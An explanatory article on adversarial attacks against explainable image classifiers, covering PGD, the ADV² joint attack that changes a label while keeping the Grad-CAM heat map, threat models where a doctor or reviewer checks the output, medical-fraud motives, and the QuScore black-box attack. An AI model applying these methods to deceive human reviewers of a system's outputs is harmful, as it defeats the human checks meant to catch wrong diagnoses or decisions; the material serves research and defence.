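# Adversarial examples against explainable models when the user cannot easily see that the prediction is wrong

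## Background: adversarial examples, explanations and the person who checks them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The change is usually too small for people to notice. An explainable model gives its user a reason with each answer, such as a heat map over an image, a few similar cases, a rule or a short text. When an attacker targets such a system, a person often sees the wrong answer before it has consequences and may notice that something is wrong. How likely they are to notice depends on what they know and what the system shows them.

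Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Explainable Machine Learning*, built examples near both ends of the range. One starts from a photograph of a curly-coated retriever in which a suit also appears. After the attack, the model labels the photograph "suit" and the heat map highlights the suit. Almost anyone can see the dog and question that label, though it is not absurd, because the photograph does contain a suit. The other example is a chest X-ray of a patient with Covid-19. The altered image looks the same as the original, but the model labels it "normal", meaning no disease. Few people can read a chest X-ray, so a patient or a hospital administrator has almost no way to question the label.

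### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Both models are classifiers, meaning functions $f$ that take an input $x$ and return one label from a fixed list. The X-ray model has three labels: normal, Covid-19 and other pneumonia. The photograph model has 1,000, from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. A neural network of this type computes a score for every label and returns the one with the highest score. Vadillo and colleagues report an accuracy on untouched images of 92.6% for the X-ray model and 74.9% for the photograph model. Since both models make mistakes without an attack, a user who sees a wrong answer has no particular reason to suspect an attacker.

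*Morphence-2.0* (2022), a paper on defences, gives the usual formal definition. Write $y_{\text{true}}$ for the correct label and $\delta$ for the attacker's change. The altered input $x' = x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x') \neq y_{\text{true}} \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert < \epsilon .$$

The number $\epsilon$ limits how far the altered input may be from the original. A common distance measure, the $L_\infty$ norm, is the largest change to any pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon$ is 8, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8.

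This limit is a proxy for human perception: researchers choose $\epsilon$ small enough that a viewer should still give $x'$ the same label as $x$. But it is only a convention about pixels, and attackers can ignore it. Someone who paints a tumour into a scan, for example, changes the evidence itself without regard to $\epsilon$. Vadillo and colleagues also point out that the definition covers only human judgement of the input. It leaves out a person who also reads the model's answer.

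### How an attacker finds the change

Attackers usually make adversarial examples by adapting the training procedure. During training, a quantity called the loss measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct label. The developer calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker leaves the weights alone, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

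Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this in many small steps. The attack comes from Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Each step follows the formula

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{t}} J(\theta, x^{t}, y_{\text{true}})\big)\Big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the network's weights and $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_{x^t} J$ has one number per pixel, which gives the direction and rate at which that pixel affects the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each pixel moves up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit. Suppose a pixel starts at 100, $\epsilon$ is 8, $\alpha$ is 2 and the gradient always points upwards. After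 four steps the pixel is at 108. A fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108.

A single run can stall at a poor solution, so attackers often start from several random points within the limit. In 2017, Madry and colleagues used as many as 100,000 random starts around an image and continued each run until the loss levelled off. They argued that attacks of this type are close to the strongest available in practice, because nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on the same gradient information. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes this method, PGD, as the standard benchmark attack.

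### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one label that the attacker has chosen. In the targeted version of PGD, the attacker computes the loss against the chosen label and changes the pixels to lower it. An untargeted attack on the Covid-19 X-ray might produce the label "pneumonia", which would still bring the patient to a doctor's attention. An attacker who wants the disease to go unnoticed would therefore use a targeted attack with "normal" as the chosen label.

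Attacks also differ in the access they require. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and training details, and can compute the gradient in the formula directly. With black-box access, the attacker knows none of this but can send inputs to the model and observe its answers. The attacker can estimate the gradient from many such queries, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. Some cases fall in between, for instance when the system reveals its confidence in every label.

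How realistic white-box access is depends on the system. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, calls white-box attacks unrealistic in that setting because outsiders cannot access the internals of a deployed detector. That reasoning does not apply to models that anyone can download. The published code for *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, by the same three authors as the 2025 survey, begins by downloading a trained X-ray model. If the system is explainable, an attacker may or may not also know how it produces its explanations. In their demonstrations, Vadillo and colleagues assume that the attacker knows this, including the settings.

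### Five kinds of explanation

Explanations can describe a model's general behaviour or justify one particular answer. Adversarial examples concern particular inputs, so what matters here is the justification of a single answer. It may take any of these forms:

- A saliency map marks the parts of an input that counted most towards the answer. On a chest X-ray it might colour a patch of the left lung red. The simplest version, which Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, set out in their survey, is the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel, nearly the same calculation that drives PGD.
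- A prototype explanation shows known examples of the predicted class that resemble the input, such as three training photographs of retrievers beside the photograph in question. If the search covers only the predicted class, as it does in the version that Vadillo and colleagues use, a wrong answer arrives with the best-matching pictures of the wrong class.
- A rule states conditions that lead to the answer: "income below 20,000 and a missed payment in the past year, therefore reject".
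- A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different answer. A bank's system might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan at a higher income.
- A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary language, for example "the lungs are clear and the heart is of normal size, so the X-ray shows no disease". A language model generates such text much as it generates the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the text describes how the model reached the answer.

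Some explanations come from a separate procedure that runs after the model has made its prediction. Others are part of how the model predicts, as in networks that classify an image by measuring its similarity to stored prototypes.

### How Grad-CAM produces a heat map

The heat maps in the dog and X-ray examples come from Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks. These are networks that pass small filters across an image, layer after layer. The last such layer produces a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, and each grid records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM estimates how much each grid matters for a given label and adds the grids up accordingly:

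1. Choose a class $c$ and take the network's score for it, $y^c$.
2. For each feature map $A^k$, calculate how $y^c$ would respond to a small change in each cell $A^k_{ij}$, and average over all $Z$ cells. The result is the weight of that map, $\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$.
3. Multiply every feature map by its weight, add them together and set negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains: $L^c = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\big)$.
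4. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the image and display it as colours.

The result is blurry. For VGG, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so on a picture 224 pixels wide each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The map shows where the evidence is, but not how the network interpreted it. A red patch on a lung could equally mean that the network detected signs of disease there or that it detected healthy tissue.

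The map also depends on the class chosen in step 1. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlights the cat and the map for "dog" the dog. This matters for interpreting an early robustness test in the 2016 paper, in which Selvaraju and colleagues altered such a picture until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, then computed the maps for "cat" and "dog". The maps still highlighted both animals, and the researchers concluded that Grad-CAM withstands adversarial noise. But a user would normally see the map for the label that the system returned, here "airliner". Unlike in later attacks, the attacker in this test also made no attempt to control any map.

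When nobody interferes, heat maps can expose real faults in a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, but its accuracy on new pictures was 82%, lower than expected. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Most doctors in the training pictures were men and most nurses were women, and after the team balanced the pictures, accuracy rose to 90%. Explanations are meant to allow this kind of check, in which someone sees that the reason for an answer is bad and distrusts the answer.

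### What a user can check

A user can see the input, the answer and the explanation, and can consider whether they fit together. Inspecting the input reveals little, because the attacker has kept the change small to avoid detection. To check the answer, the user has to classify the case independently, which is easy for a photo of a dog and hard for an X-ray.

More people can check the explanation than can check the answer. Someone who cannot diagnose anything from an X-ray can still see that a heat map highlights a corner of the picture outside the patient's body. People also don't need special knowledge to notice that an explanation doesn't match the answer, such as when the label is "suit" but the heat map is centred on the dog. An explanation is coherent if it appears to fit both the input and the stated answer, whether or not the answer is right. An incoherent explanation is therefore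 a reason for doubt, but a coherent one is only weak evidence that the answer is correct, and weaker still if an attacker may have made it look coherent.

People also make many mistakes when reading these maps. In one of the 2016 experiments, 43 online crowd workers saw visualisations made from pictures containing two kinds of object and had to name the object each visualisation was about. With the best method, a sharpened form of Grad-CAM, they were right 61% of the time. In another experiment, 54 workers compared explanations from two networks and rated the more accurate network as more reliable, by an average of 1.27 points on a scale from −2 to +2. This result is encouraging for choosing between models, but it has little bearing on attacks, because Selvaraju and colleagues used only images that both networks had classified correctly and so did not test whether workers could spot a wrong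 prediction.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Selvaraju and colleagues call these workers "untrained users", presumably meaning people without training in machine learning. But the task was to recognise everyday objects, and the workers were as expert at that as anyone. In this literature, "expert" and "novice" can refer to several kinds of expertise, and studies often measure one kind and discuss another.

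Domain expertise is the knowledge needed to judge the case without the model. A radiologist has it for chest X-rays, and nearly every adult has it for telling a dog from a suit. It is specific to a task, so the same radiologist may be unable to tell a curly-coated retriever from an Irish water spaniel.

A user with partial expertise can make some of the distinctions a task requires but not others. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of a person who can recognise an animal as a reptile but cannot name the species. This person would reject the label "bird" but accept almost any reptile. A user may also be able to find the relevant evidence but not interpret it, like someone who can find the dark spot on a photograph of skin but cannot say whether it is cancer.

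General education, which studies usually record as years of schooling or highest degree, is easy to ask about but is a poor guide to either. A lawyer with a doctorate reads a chest X-ray no better than most people do. Familiarity with AI is a separate factor. A software engineer may know that Grad-CAM maps are coarse and that a network can be confidently wrong, and may therefore put less weight on a neat heat map. This knowledge is useful as a reason for general caution, but it doesn't help the engineer tell which X-ray has the wrong label.

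A study that recruits university graduates online and shows them medical images is testing people with almost no domain expertise, however educated they are. Vadillo and colleagues concede that expertise is hard to quantify formally, and researchers tend to use job titles or years of practice instead. A more direct measure is how often a person correctly classifies cases in the domain without a model's help.

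## Threats when the user sees the input, the answer and the explanation

The usual definition of an adversarial example leaves out the person who reads the answer, so Vadillo and colleagues published a framework in 2021 that includes this person, and they extended it in their 2025 survey. They add the user's own judgement of the input, $h(x)$, to the model's answer, $f(x)$, and the correct label, $y$. The correct label is not available to the model or the user when the case comes up. The user can also be wrong, mostly on difficult tasks such as diagnosis or on ambiguous inputs, such as a sentence that may or may not be sarcastic.

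### Who is right about the answer

There are four combinations:

- Both are right: $f(x) = h(x) = y$. The user accepts a correct answer.
- Only the user is right: $f(x) \neq h(x) = y$. The user sees an answer that looks wrong, and it is wrong.
- Only the model is right: $h(x) \neq f(x) = y$. The user disagrees with a correct answer and may overrule it.
- Both are wrong: $f(x) \neq y$ and $h(x) \neq y$. If they have made the same mistake, the user takes the answer as confirmation. If they have made different mistakes, the user rejects the answer, but for a bad reason.

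An ordinary attack alters an input that the model and the user both classify correctly so that only the user still does. The attacker keeps the change invisible so that the user's classification, $h(x)$, stays the same. This works against the attacker when a competent user can see the model's answer. A radiologist who would have recognised Covid-19 in the original X-ray still recognises it in the altered one, so the label "normal" contradicts what they see. They can overrule the label without suspecting an attack, as long as they trust their own reading and have the authority to act on it.

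An ordinary adversarial attack can still work when nobody can act in time. If a self-driving car misreads an altered traffic sign, a passenger may well see the mistake, but this only helps if someone takes over quickly enough. A filter that screens millions of online posts makes most of its decisions without human review. In both cases, the attacker can ignore the explanation and focus on changing the answer. Vadillo and colleagues also mention systems whose decisions override the expert's, such as those that assess credit risk or predict criminal reoffending. The expert may see the error in these systems but be unable to correct it.

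The framework makes an important simplification by treating $h(x)$ as a judgement about the input alone. People often change their minds after they see the model's answer, and a user without domain expertise may have no judgement of their own to compare with it. Unless they state otherwise, Vadillo and colleagues assume an expert who can classify the case independently.

### Human error confirmation

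Suppose a doctor misses the signs of Covid-19 on a patient's chest X-ray and records "normal". The hospital's model correctly answers "Covid-19", and the disagreement would normally prompt a second look. If an attacker alters the image so that the model also answers "normal", the doctor loses that reason to look again. Vadillo and colleagues call this human error confirmation. In their notation, the attacker starts from $h(x) \neq f(x) = y$ and forces $f(x) = h(x) \neq y$, where $h(x)$ is the human's answer, $f(x)$ is the model's and $y$ is the correct one.

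The attack exploits a case that the doctor has already misjudged, so the model's wrong answer is the one they expected. Seeing the answer therefore does not protect them, and their training doesn't help much.

Such cases are hard for the attacker to find. If a doctor misses 10 of 100 Covid-19 patients and the attacker makes the model answer "normal" for all 100, the model confirms 10 wrong diagnoses but contradicts 90 correct ones. The doctor would probably stop trusting it after the first few contradictions. To stay hidden, the attacker has to target only images that the doctor has misread or is likely to misread, perhaps by looking at draft reports or by choosing the kind of image on which specialists often disagree. Vadillo and colleagues describe this attack but did not demonstrate it, so they offer no evidence on how practical it is.

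### Adding the explanation

An explanation is another output that the user can compare with their own judgement and that the attacker can control. Vadillo and colleagues write $A_f(x)$ for the model's explanation and $A_h(x)$ for the one that the user would give. They write $A_f(x) \approx A_h(x)$ when the user agrees with the model's explanation, and $A_f(x) \sim y$ when that explanation is consistent with the reasons for class $y$. An explanation can support the right class without being the right reason. For example, "the applicant is too young" is a coherent reason to refuse a loan, even if the real reason is a low salary.

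The table assumes a user who would classify the case correctly without help.

| Model's answer | Model's explanation | What the user would notice | What the attacker might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Misleading | Nothing wrong with the answer. The explanation looks odd only to someone who would have given a different reason. | A wrong treatment, or a rejected applicant who corrects the wrong thing |
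| Wrong | Supports the wrong answer | The answer conflicts with the user's judgement, but the reason for it looks sound. | A user who gives way to the model |
| Wrong | Fits neither the wrong answer nor the truth | Both the answer and the reason look wrong. | A user who loses trust in the system |
| Wrong | Fits the truth | The reason looks right, but the answer does not seem to follow from it. | A user who accepts another plausible class |

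Vadillo and colleagues illustrated all four cases with the Covid-19 X-ray, using Grad-CAM heat maps. They controlled the map by penalizing the distance between the map they got and the map they wanted.

**A right answer with a misleading explanation.** The model still answered "Covid-19", but the researchers blanked out the left half of the original heat map. A doctor who relied on the map might overlook disease in one lung. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey by Pachl, Langer and colleagues of research up to March 2024, gives a similar example with a CT scan. The diagnosis is unchanged, but the highlighted region has moved, so the radiologist takes the biopsy from the wrong place. Users cannot detect the attack by comparing the answer with their own judgement, because the two agree. An attacker could also use it to harm a system's reputation, for instance by making a loan refusal appear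 to rest on the applicant's religion. A harmless-looking explanation can also hide a real bias.

An attacker can pair a wrong answer with an explanation that supports it. Vadillo and colleagues regard this case as the most direct extension of adversarial examples to explainable models. In one example, the wrong label was "normal" and the heat map covered both lungs fairly evenly. A user can take this to mean that the model examined both lungs and found no disease. With the label "Covid-19", the same map would be much less convincing because it would not show where the disease was, so the attacker has to choose an explanation that suits the answer.

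**A wrong answer with an irrelevant explanation.** The label was again "normal", but the map highlighted almost everything except the lungs. This attack is the hardest to hide. The 2025 survey gives its purpose as reducing trust in the model, so an attacker who wants a hospital to abandon a system might choose it. An irrelevant explanation can also arise by accident. When the researchers ran an ordinary attack, which targets only the label, the map moved to the centre and right edge of the picture, mostly to areas that don't matter for the diagnosis. They warn that an ordinary attack won't always disturb the map this way, so users can't rely on this sign.

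An attacker can make the model's answer wrong while keeping an explanation that fits the true class. In a medical image, the researchers changed the label to "normal" and preserved the original heat map. A doctor would agree that the highlighted areas are the places to look, but if those areas contain visible disease, they contradict the answer. The attacker can avoid this contradiction with an ambiguous explanation, one that fits the true class and the false class equally well. In a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, the researchers changed the label to "Kuvasz", another large white breed, and kept the heat map on the dog, where it supports both breeds equally well.

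Two doctors assessed the X-ray attacks and endorsed what Vadillo and colleagues say about them. Their assessment is a useful check on the medical reasoning, but it does not test whether the attacks would deceive doctors. That would require showing the X-rays to doctors who did not know about the attack and counting how many accepted the wrong answer.

The list also has a gap, because once Vadillo and colleagues add explanations, they assume that the user has classified the input correctly. In all three cases with a wrong answer, the explanation therefore has to overcome a correct judgement. Misleading the user would take less persuasion if the user had already made the same mistake and the model agreed and gave a reason. This combination is probably the most dangerous one for an expert.

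### What the attacker can reach

An attacker may be able to change the input, the model or the software that produces the explanation. The user may see the same screen in all three cases, but each attack requires different access, and only a change to the input is an adversarial example.

Changing the input requires the least access, at least if the attacker only cares about the answer. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trained classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and close-up photographs of moles. With full knowledge of the models, they used PGD to reduce accuracy to zero on all three tasks. When they instead made adversarial examples using separately trained networks of the same design, the original classifiers' accuracy fell from 91.0% to 0.01% on retinas, from 94.9% to 15.1% on chest X-rays and from 87.6%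 to 37.9% on moles. These were undefended networks from 2018, but the experiment shows why keeping the weights secret offers little protection on its own when many developers start from the same few designs.

Some attackers could act before the image is captured. In the same experiments, a printed-style patch that worked on any image reduced accuracy below 10%, even on classifiers whose weights the attacker did not know. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an eye doctor who fixes such a patch to the camera lens so that a remote system classifies every patient as diseased. But the patch is visible, so anyone who looks at the picture may ask what it is.

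Controlling the explanation usually takes more knowledge of the system. Pachl and colleagues say that most published attacks on explanations assume the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method. They therefore see developers and malicious insiders as the likely attackers, although a skilled outsider could use existing tools after gaining enough access.

An insider can also tamper with the model. Baniecki and Biecek list adversarial examples, data poisoning, direct manipulation of the model and backdoors among the most common threats to explanations. In data poisoning, the attacker adds misleading examples to the training data. With a backdoor, a particular pattern in the input switches the model between its original and manipulated explanations. Pachl and colleagues describe a bank's fraud detector whose weights an attacker has changed. The detector labels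 fraudulent transactions as legitimate, and the explanations make those transactions look ordinary to the person reviewing them.

A third way to attack is through the software that computes and displays the explanation. An attacker who controls this software can change the reasons users see without changing the model. The attacker cannot change the answers, so users will often see a correct answer with a misleading explanation. But every model makes some mistakes without being attacked, and the tampered software could give convincing reasons for those too.

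### Who would want to do this

The most detailed discussion of motives concerns American health care. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues point out that doctors and hospitals want insurers to pay as much as possible, while insurers want to pay as little as possible. If an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only when its classifier finds the mole malignant, a dermatologist who is paid per operation has a reason to alter the photograph. The 2018 paper mentions a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures.

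Insurers required to cover eye surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic damage to the retina could also save money by adding noise to images of mild cases. A drug company could alter patients' post-treatment scans so that an algorithm measures the tumours as smaller than they are. Some attackers might mean well. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller and types phrases into the record that will get the prescription past an insurer's risk model.

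People already manipulate such systems by simpler methods. Upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the one provided, is widespread. In a less clear-cut case, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject that combination. It advised them to bill instead for the component conditions, such as high blood pressure. Each code is true, but the doctor has chosen the set that the insurer's system will accept. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the incentives for more technical attacks already exist.

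These are good reasons to expect attacks on medical models, though they fit some of the cases above better than others. In most of these scenarios, the attacker works within the health system, often as the treating doctor, and wants to deceive another organisation's automated check. A claims auditor or trial reviewer would read any explanation, so a fraudster has a reason to make it look right. However, Finlayson and colleagues changed only the answer in their experiments. An attacker who wanted to mislead a treating doctor about a patient would need another motive, such as sabotage, and neither paper develops that scenario.

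### Do real attackers have easier means?

An attacker with a motive doesn't necessarily need adversarial noise. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would need to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. A subtler change might help an attacker because it is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer, but a cruder one would usually be enough.

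In a well-known example, researchers altered stop signs so that self-driving cars misread them. This takes expertise and may fail in a different light or from a different angle. Anyone can knock a sign over or cover it with a bag, which works against every model.

Attackers can also keep trying inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across handwritten digits and submitted them to a classifier that had withstood every attack within the usual limit on pixel changes. They typically needed six attempts to find an error. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, partly disagreed with the emphasis on how many mistakes a model makes. He thought security depends more on whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them at will and transfer them between models, all of which adversarial noise makes possible.

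Several of Gilmer and colleagues' examples involve a person who checks the machine, and these are the most relevant to explainable models. A driver might alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but staff can look at the photograph, and the error only draws their attention. A forger might alter a cheque so that a bank's network reads a larger sum, but a clerk who compares the image with the transaction will reverse it sooner. At a guarded entrance with face recognition, the system may show the guard the stored picture it matched to the visitor, which is in effect a prototype explanation. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an intruder would prefer a good prosthetic mask to patterned glasses, because the mask deceives the guard as well as the camera.

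When a person checks the machine's output, attackers have less reason to fool only the machine and more reason to use attacks that also fool the person. The mask changes the evidence the reviewer sees. A joint attack, which controls both the answer and the explanation, leaves the evidence unchanged and tries to make the reviewer doubt their own reading of it. The mask is plainly the better choice against a guard who can compare two faces, but an attacker has less need to change the evidence when the reviewer is a claims clerk who cannot tell a benign mole from a malignant one.

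In medicine, an attacker also has a reason to prefer adversarial noise to the simplest alternative, submitting a picture of somebody else's melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues note that X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones and catch the swap. Adversarial noise leaves the identifying features in place. The attacker could also add noise only to borderline cases, on which specialists disagree anyway, so a reviewer who doubted the model's answer would struggle to prove it wrong.

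This reply is only partly convincing, because it depends on identity checks that were hypothetical at the time and because borderline cases give a fraudster other options. The mole classifier misjudged about one in eight unaltered images, and it would presumably do worse on borderline moles. A dermatologist could photograph the same mole from several angles and submit whichever picture the model called malignant. The *Science* article describes rotation as an effective attack and an ethical grey area, since a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. Noise is more reliable. With full access to the model, it worked on every image in the 2018 tests. That reliability matters much more to someone who plans to submit thousands of claims than to someone with a single doubtful case.

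The real attacks that Gilmer and colleagues could cite in 2018 were mostly crude and aimed at automated systems. Spammers composed images from scratch to get past filters, and pirates cropped or re-filmed broadcasts to evade copyright detectors. In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre where two of them worked, added that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside research. Both statements are more than seven years old and predate much of the work on attacks that also control the explanation.

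## How an attacker controls the answer and the explanation together

An ordinary adversarial attack does not control the explanation, so the heat map may reveal the attack. To avoid this, an attacker can treat the explanation as another output of the system and look for one change to the input that produces both the answer and the explanation they want.

In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), Zhang, Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a general attack called ADV². The networks they attacked are now old, but several later attacks have the same structure.

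### The joint loss

The attacker starts with an image $x_\circ$ that the model classifies correctly, chooses a wrong label $c_t$ and a target heat map $m_t$, and looks for the image $x$ that solves

$$\min_x \; \ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f(x), c_t\big) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{int}}\big(g(x; f), m_t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_\circ \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $g$ is the explanation method, which produces a heat map from the image and the classifier.

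- The prediction loss, $\ell_{\text{prd}}$, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%.
- The explanation loss, $\ell_{\text{int}}$, is the squared difference between the current heat map and the target map, added up over all pixels. It is zero when the maps are identical.
- The weight $\lambda$ balances the two losses. At zero, the formula describes an ordinary targeted attack. If $\lambda$ is very large, the search may match the map closely without ever changing the label.
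- The limit $\epsilon$ caps the change to any pixel, as in an ordinary attack.

The search uses PGD, the step-by-step method described earlier, on the sum of the two losses. Zhang and colleagues found it inefficient to pursue both aims from the start, so they first ran an ordinary attack for a few hundred steps to find an image with the wrong label. They then added the explanation loss and searched nearby for an image that also had the target heat map. In their main tests, the target was the heat map of the unaltered image, so the label changed while the map stayed the same. A different target may suit a particular user better, but the formula is the same.

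### Why gradient maps and masks need different methods

PGD can lower the explanation loss only if it can calculate how a small change to a pixel would alter the heat map. This is easy for class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. Both methods add up weighted feature maps, so the attacker can calculate each pixel's effect on the sum by ordinary backpropagation.

Gradient maps are harder to control. They consist of one gradient per pixel, so the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient. The networks in these tests used the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network's score changes at a constant rate until the input crosses a boundary, where the rate jumps. For example, if a model has one input and its score rises by 1 per unit below the boundary and by 5 per unit above it, moving the input from 0.001 below the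 boundary to 0.001 above it raises the score by only 0.006, but the gradient goes from 1 to 5.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, uses this geometry to explain why a tiny change to the input can transform a gradient map while the prediction barely moves. The geometry also makes such changes hard for PGD to find. The gradient map is constant between boundaries, so its derivative there is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. Zhang and colleagues got round this by replacing ReLU's abrupt change of slope with a gradual one when calculating the attack, without altering the model under attack.

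A mask explanation poses another problem because no fixed formula produces it. The method searches for the smallest part of the image that, when replaced with noise, makes the probability of the predicted label collapse. This search would have to start again whenever the attacker changed the image. To avoid this, ADV² alternates between updating the mask slightly for the current image and changing the image so that the mask's next update moves it towards the target. The estimated mask gradually drifts from the one the real method would produce, so Zhang and colleagues recalculated the real mask periodically, for instance every 50 rounds.

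They also attacked RTS, a method that trains a separate network to produce the mask in one pass. For all four types, they assumed full access to both the classifier and the explanation method.

### What the tests measured

Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the target network classified correctly and chose a random wrong label for each. They tested two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with each of the four explanation methods. ADV² produced the chosen label for 96% to 100% of the images, and the networks gave that label an average probability of at least 0.98. An ordinary PGD attack did about as well, so controlling the explanation map too did little to weaken the attack on the prediction.

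To compare two heat maps, the researchers kept only the pixels above a threshold and calculated the intersection over union, which is the number of pixels marked in both maps divided by the number marked in at least one. When the attack included the explanation loss, the average overlap between the attacked and original maps was above 0.5 for every method and above 0.9 for RTS. An ordinary attack on ResNet-50, without that loss, changed the maps more, leaving an overlap of only 0.21 for masks and 0.29 for RTS.

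The researchers repeated the test on a competition-winning classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. The overlap exceeded 0.62 for all four explanation methods.

These numbers are computed measures of how similar two heat maps are. Zhang and colleagues could not tell the maps apart by eye, but they did not show them to dermatologists or other users, so the tests do not establish that anyone would be deceived. They took the threshold of 0.5 from object detection, where it is used to judge whether a program has found an object. Two maps with the same number of marked pixels reach 0.5 when they share two-thirds of those pixels, and whether a dermatologist would notice the difference depends on where the remaining third lies. A map that closely resembles the original may also fit the new label poorly, and a user would check that fit.

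### The prediction–interpretation gap

ADV² seems to have conflicting aims, since a different answer should come with a different reason. Zhang and colleagues suggested that it succeeds because the answer and the explanation are partly independent, which they called the prediction–interpretation gap. An invented example shows how the gap can arise even in a very simple model.

Suppose a model takes one lesion pixel and 100 background pixels as input. It multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts 1.5 to get a score. A positive score means "disease" and a negative one means "healthy". The lesion pixel has a value of 1 and a weight of 2. Each background pixel has a value of 0 and a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. The score is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the model answers "disease".

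The attacker now shifts every background pixel by 0.06, downwards if its weight is positive and upwards if its weight is negative. Each background pixel then contributes −0.006, and the score becomes

$$2.0 - 100 \times 0.006 - 1.5 = -0.1 .$$

The prediction is now "healthy", but a map of each pixel's contribution still shows 2.0 at the lesion and −0.006 everywhere else, so a viewer sees only the lesion.

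This map gives every contribution correctly, but people notice one large value and overlook 100 small ones that together reverse the answer. Larger images make the attack easier. A 224-by-224 image has about 50,000 pixels, and if they all had weights of this size, shifting each pixel by 0.00012 would be enough to reverse the answer.

Zhang and colleagues proved a related result for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the input. If the original image is the reference, the model's output cannot change by more than the sum of the absolute changes in the map's pixels. In the linear example, both are 0.6. The attacker therefore cannot change the answer without changing this kind of map, but can spread the change across so many pixels that nobody sees it.

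Other tests of ADV² suggest that attackers have even more freedom with real networks. In one test, the researchers chose a random wrong label and a target map showing a rectangle or circle in a random place. ResNet-50 gave the chosen label for 99% to 100% of the images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the CAM maps differed from the random shape by an average of 0.04 per pixel and from the original map by 0.50. The researchers could also make the network assign an image to one class while its heat map imitated that of a picture from another class.

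Gradient maps were harder to control. They differed from the random shape by 0.10 and from the original map by 0.16, so they had moved only part of the way toward the random shape. This is probably because the attack uses the gradient to change the answer, which makes it difficult to control the gradient at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gap exists because each explanation method captures only one aspect of a network. For example, CAM uses the network's internal feature maps, while mask methods measure how its answer responds to changes in the input. In support of this, they found that an image built to control one type of map rarely controlled another. CAM maps differed from the originals by only 0.05 for images built against CAM, but by 0.24 for images built against gradient maps, about the same as after an ordinary attack. Showing several types of explanation might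 therefore expose an attack, although an attacker could add a loss term for each.

### Attacks from outside the system

An outsider usually cannot see a model's weights. Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023), in *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, developed an attack called QuScore that needs only the target model's score for each label. The attacker begins with a substitute network and runs a joint attack on it, which yields a set of altered images that change the substitute's answer but keep its heat map. The attacker then tries these on the real target:

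1. Pick two of the altered images at random and send them to the target.
2. Note which of them comes closer to changing the answer.
3. Build a new image that takes about 70% of its pixels from the better one and the rest from the other, with an occasional random mutation.
4. Stop if the new image changes the answer. Otherwise, put it in place of the worse image and repeat.

QuScore succeeded on 95% to 100% of images, using about 150 queries on average. It was tested against four convolutional networks, with either CAM or gradient maps as the explanation.

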